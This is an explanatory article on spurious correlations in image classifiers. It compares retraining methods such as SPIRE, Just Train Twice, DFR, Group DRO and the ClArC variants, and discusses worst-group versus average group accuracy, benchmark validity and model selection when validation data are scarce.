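Suppose three normally trained detectors score 44.0, 46.0 and 48.0, and their retrained versions score 45.0, 47.1 and 49.2. Retraining improved the scores by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Without pairing each detector with its retrained version, a gain of about 1 point would look like noise, because each set of scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

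For eight runs, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is 2.36 × (standard deviation of the differences) / √8. The table gives this margin, calculated from the standard deviations reported for SPIRE.

| Score | Change with SPIRE |
|---|---|
| Balanced average precision | +1.1 ± 0.4 |
| Mean average precision, original data | −0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Mean average precision, UnRel | +2.4 ± 1.1 |
| Mean average precision, SpatialSense | +0.4 ± 0.4 |

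The gain on the balanced distribution and the loss on the original data are both small, but unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. The gain on SpatialSense is borderline. These margins don't include sampling error in the test pictures, because all eight runs used the same pictures and an unusual set would affect every run.

Taken alone, the racket detector's results are less convincing evidence that reliance fell. In a separate experiment, SPIRE reduced the detector's average recall gap by 31.3% and its average hallucination gap by 27.3%, but balanced average precision rose by only 0.6 ± 1.1 points. Average precision on the original data fell from 93.9 to 92.9. Nearly all the rackets in that data appear with people, so the recall gap may have shrunk partly because the detector found fewer rackets with people.

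### Reducing reliance on one feature can hurt another group

A picture can contain several spurious features, and a classifier may use all of them. In UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars, both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car.

Li and colleagues, who introduced UrbanCars in 2023, measured three gaps. Each is the difference between accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and accuracy on pictures where only the background conflicts with the car, only the object does, or both do. They found that reducing a model's reliance on either the background or the object could widen the gap for the other, and named this problem after the game Whac-a-Mole.

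Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Alavi reports that on UrbanCars this method closed the background gap but widened the object gap to −16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%, so anyone checking only that number would have missed the wider object gap.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model, in which each feature adds to the score for the correct class if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it if it conflicts. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the bird itself contributes 3 points, the background 4 and a watermark 2:

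| Picture | Normal training | Ignores the watermark | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the watermark conflicts | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the background conflicts | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both conflict | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | −1 | 1 |

Before the change, the classifier is correct when only the background conflicts with the bird, because the bird and the watermark together outweigh the background. Once the classifier stops using the watermark, the bird alone doesn't outweigh the background, so the answer becomes wrong even though the classifier gives the background no more weight than before.

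In this model, learning to ignore another spurious feature never reduces the lowest total, so worst-group accuracy can't get worse. The classifier doesn't always need to ignore every spurious feature. Ignoring the background is enough here, because the bird's 3 points outweigh the watermark's 2.

To test this on photographs, Alavi used the version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. In the training pictures, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. A normally trained network was 98.9% accurate on pictures with the same proportions, but 66.5% accurate on the worst group.

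Training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark conflicted fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background conflicted from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Someone who checked only the watermark after the first change might conclude that the network had come to rely on it more. The accuracies in all the groups show that the change helped overall, but measuring those accuracies takes many more pictures, because two features give eight combinations of features and label instead of four. If the background and watermark in the bird pictures vary independently, both conflict with the label in only 5% × 10% = 0.5% of pictures.

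The model's guarantee for the worst group doesn't hold for every other group. In another experiment, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added features, such as a coloured tint and a border. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average even for pictures whose conflicting features the network had learned to ignore. Alavi attributes the drop to animals that the network had recognised only with help from the remaining features.

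### Redundant features can hide from prediction changes

If many features support the same answer, changing one may not change the prediction, even though the classifier uses them all. Suppose a classifier uses eight features worth 1 point each, and the target itself also contributes 1 point. When everything agrees with the label, the total is 9. Reversing one feature lowers the total to 7, so the prediction stays the same. The total becomes negative only after five reversals.

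Alavi added eight such features to the cat and dog pictures and ran two tests to detect them. The first, based on prediction changes, detected none in 3 of 5 training runs. The second measured how much each edit changed the score margin (the difference between the two classes' scores) and detected all eight. Retraining the network to ignore these features then raised worst-group accuracy to 71.2%.

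A prediction-change rate near zero can mean that the model still relies on the edited feature, but the other features are enough to keep its predictions the same. A recall gap can also be small because natural pictures without one feature may still contain the others. Measuring score changes helps, but almost any edit changes the score a little, so the comparison needs placebo edits that leave the suspected feature intact. Editing several suspected features in the same picture can also reveal reliance that single edits miss.

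Features that an edit doesn't target can still affect accuracy. When Alavi trained the network to ignore only four of the eight features, accuracy on pictures where some of the other four conflicted fell by 42.4 points on average.

### Whether worst-group accuracy should decide

Many researchers rank retraining methods by worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues object to using it alone because it trades off against worst-case precision. They describe it as essentially a measure of recall, which does not capture how many of a classifier's positive answers are false alarms. On the datasets they plot, however, worst-group accuracy tends to rise with average group accuracy.

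Such a trade-off could arise with the racket detector. Suppose a lower decision threshold raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 60% on Just Main and from 86.6% to 92% on Both, but also raised the false-alarm rate on Just Spurious from 0.5% to 2%. Worst-group accuracy would improve by almost 19 points. But Just Spurious makes up half of COCO, so the extra false alarms would cut precision on the original mix from 91% to about 73%. The change might be acceptable for a photo search, but not for a system that acts on every detection.

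Another difficulty is that a method's ranking depends on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of many methods on several public benchmarks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings.

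The researchers propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Normal training should produce unequal accuracies between groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To measure how similar two problems are, they use:

K = log (probability of the worst group's correct labels under a reweighted model / their probability under a normally trained model)

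Training for the reweighted model gives more weight to pictures from small groups. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a major reason the task is difficult.

The next table shows four benchmarks. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how much more a benchmark agrees with benchmarks of similar K than with those of different K.

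| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI fails only the third. Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to the K of one's own data. Computing K requires labels for the spurious feature, and errors in those labels make K less reliable.

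The disagreement over DFR is weaker evidence against worst-group accuracy than it first appears. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, and Yang and colleagues don't classify it as a spurious-correlation dataset. Some combinations of object and setting never occur in its training data, which is a different problem from spurious correlation. Its 17,483 test pictures fall into as many as 360 groups, with fewer than 50 pictures each on average, so chance strongly affects which group is worst. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, where the methods had no group labels, DFR ranked first on both datasets.

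### When average and worst-group accuracy disagree

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) uses average group accuracy as its main metric because its researchers considered no group more important than another. They compared five ways of correcting a classifier on nine versions of five datasets. Eight of these versions had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with 8 training and 2 validation pictures in each minority group.

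Average and worst-group accuracy usually improved together. The table shows some exceptions.

| Task and spurious feature | Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Group DRO | 51.1% → 61.3% | 1.8% → 50.3% |
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | P-ClArC | 51.1% → 78.6% | 1.8% → 37.3% |
| Blond hair; sex | DFR | 72.7% → 73.1% | 38.2% → 35.8% |
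| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | RR-ClArC | 75.4% → 75.1% | 42.1% → 54.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | CFKD | 75.4% → 75.4% | 42.1% → 36.2% |

Group DRO is the method by Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group. P-ClArC removes the spurious feature from the network's internal representation, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. CFKD generates edited pictures that change the classifier's answer, and a teacher picks out those whose correct label stayed the same. The classifier then trains on these as well. (CFKD shares its full name, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, with the CKD method in the face experiments, but works differently.)

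On the squares, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 13 points higher than P-ClArC's, but its average group accuracy is 17 points lower. Guessing would give about 50% in every group, so Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 50.3% shows only that the network no longer gets that group systematically wrong. The averages show that P-ClArC's network recognises the squares much better overall.

On the tissue images, RR-ClArC and CFKD end up with almost the same average accuracy, but RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy is 19 points higher, and this difference matters more. If the worst group were images of cancer from one hospital, a clinic there would have good reason to prefer RR-ClArC. In such cases, the individual group accuracies are a better basis for choosing a method than either summary.

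CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. One of the study's two authors also developed CFKD. In place of a human expert, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, which gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. The ranking therefore depends on having an expert as accurate as that network.

### Choosing a retrained model by chance

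Developers often retrain a classifier with many different settings and keep the version with the best validation score. If a minority group has only two validation pictures, the classifier's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time in each of two such groups has about a 6% chance of getting all four pictures right. Among 100 equally poor versions, about six would score 100% on both groups.

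The study's results on the follicle images show how much this can reduce accuracy. The smaller groups had more than two validation pictures each, but still few. The P-ClArC version with the best validation score had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test pictures, while another version that differed only in how it represented the spurious feature reached 81.1%.

Larger datasets allow a more reliable choice between versions of a model, even without labels for the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules with an ideal one that picks the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing the version with the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the ideal on average across six datasets, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below.

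When there are very few minority pictures, trying fewer settings also reduces the risk. Group DRO needed far less tuning than P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, and the reproducibility study suggests this is one reason its results were more consistent.
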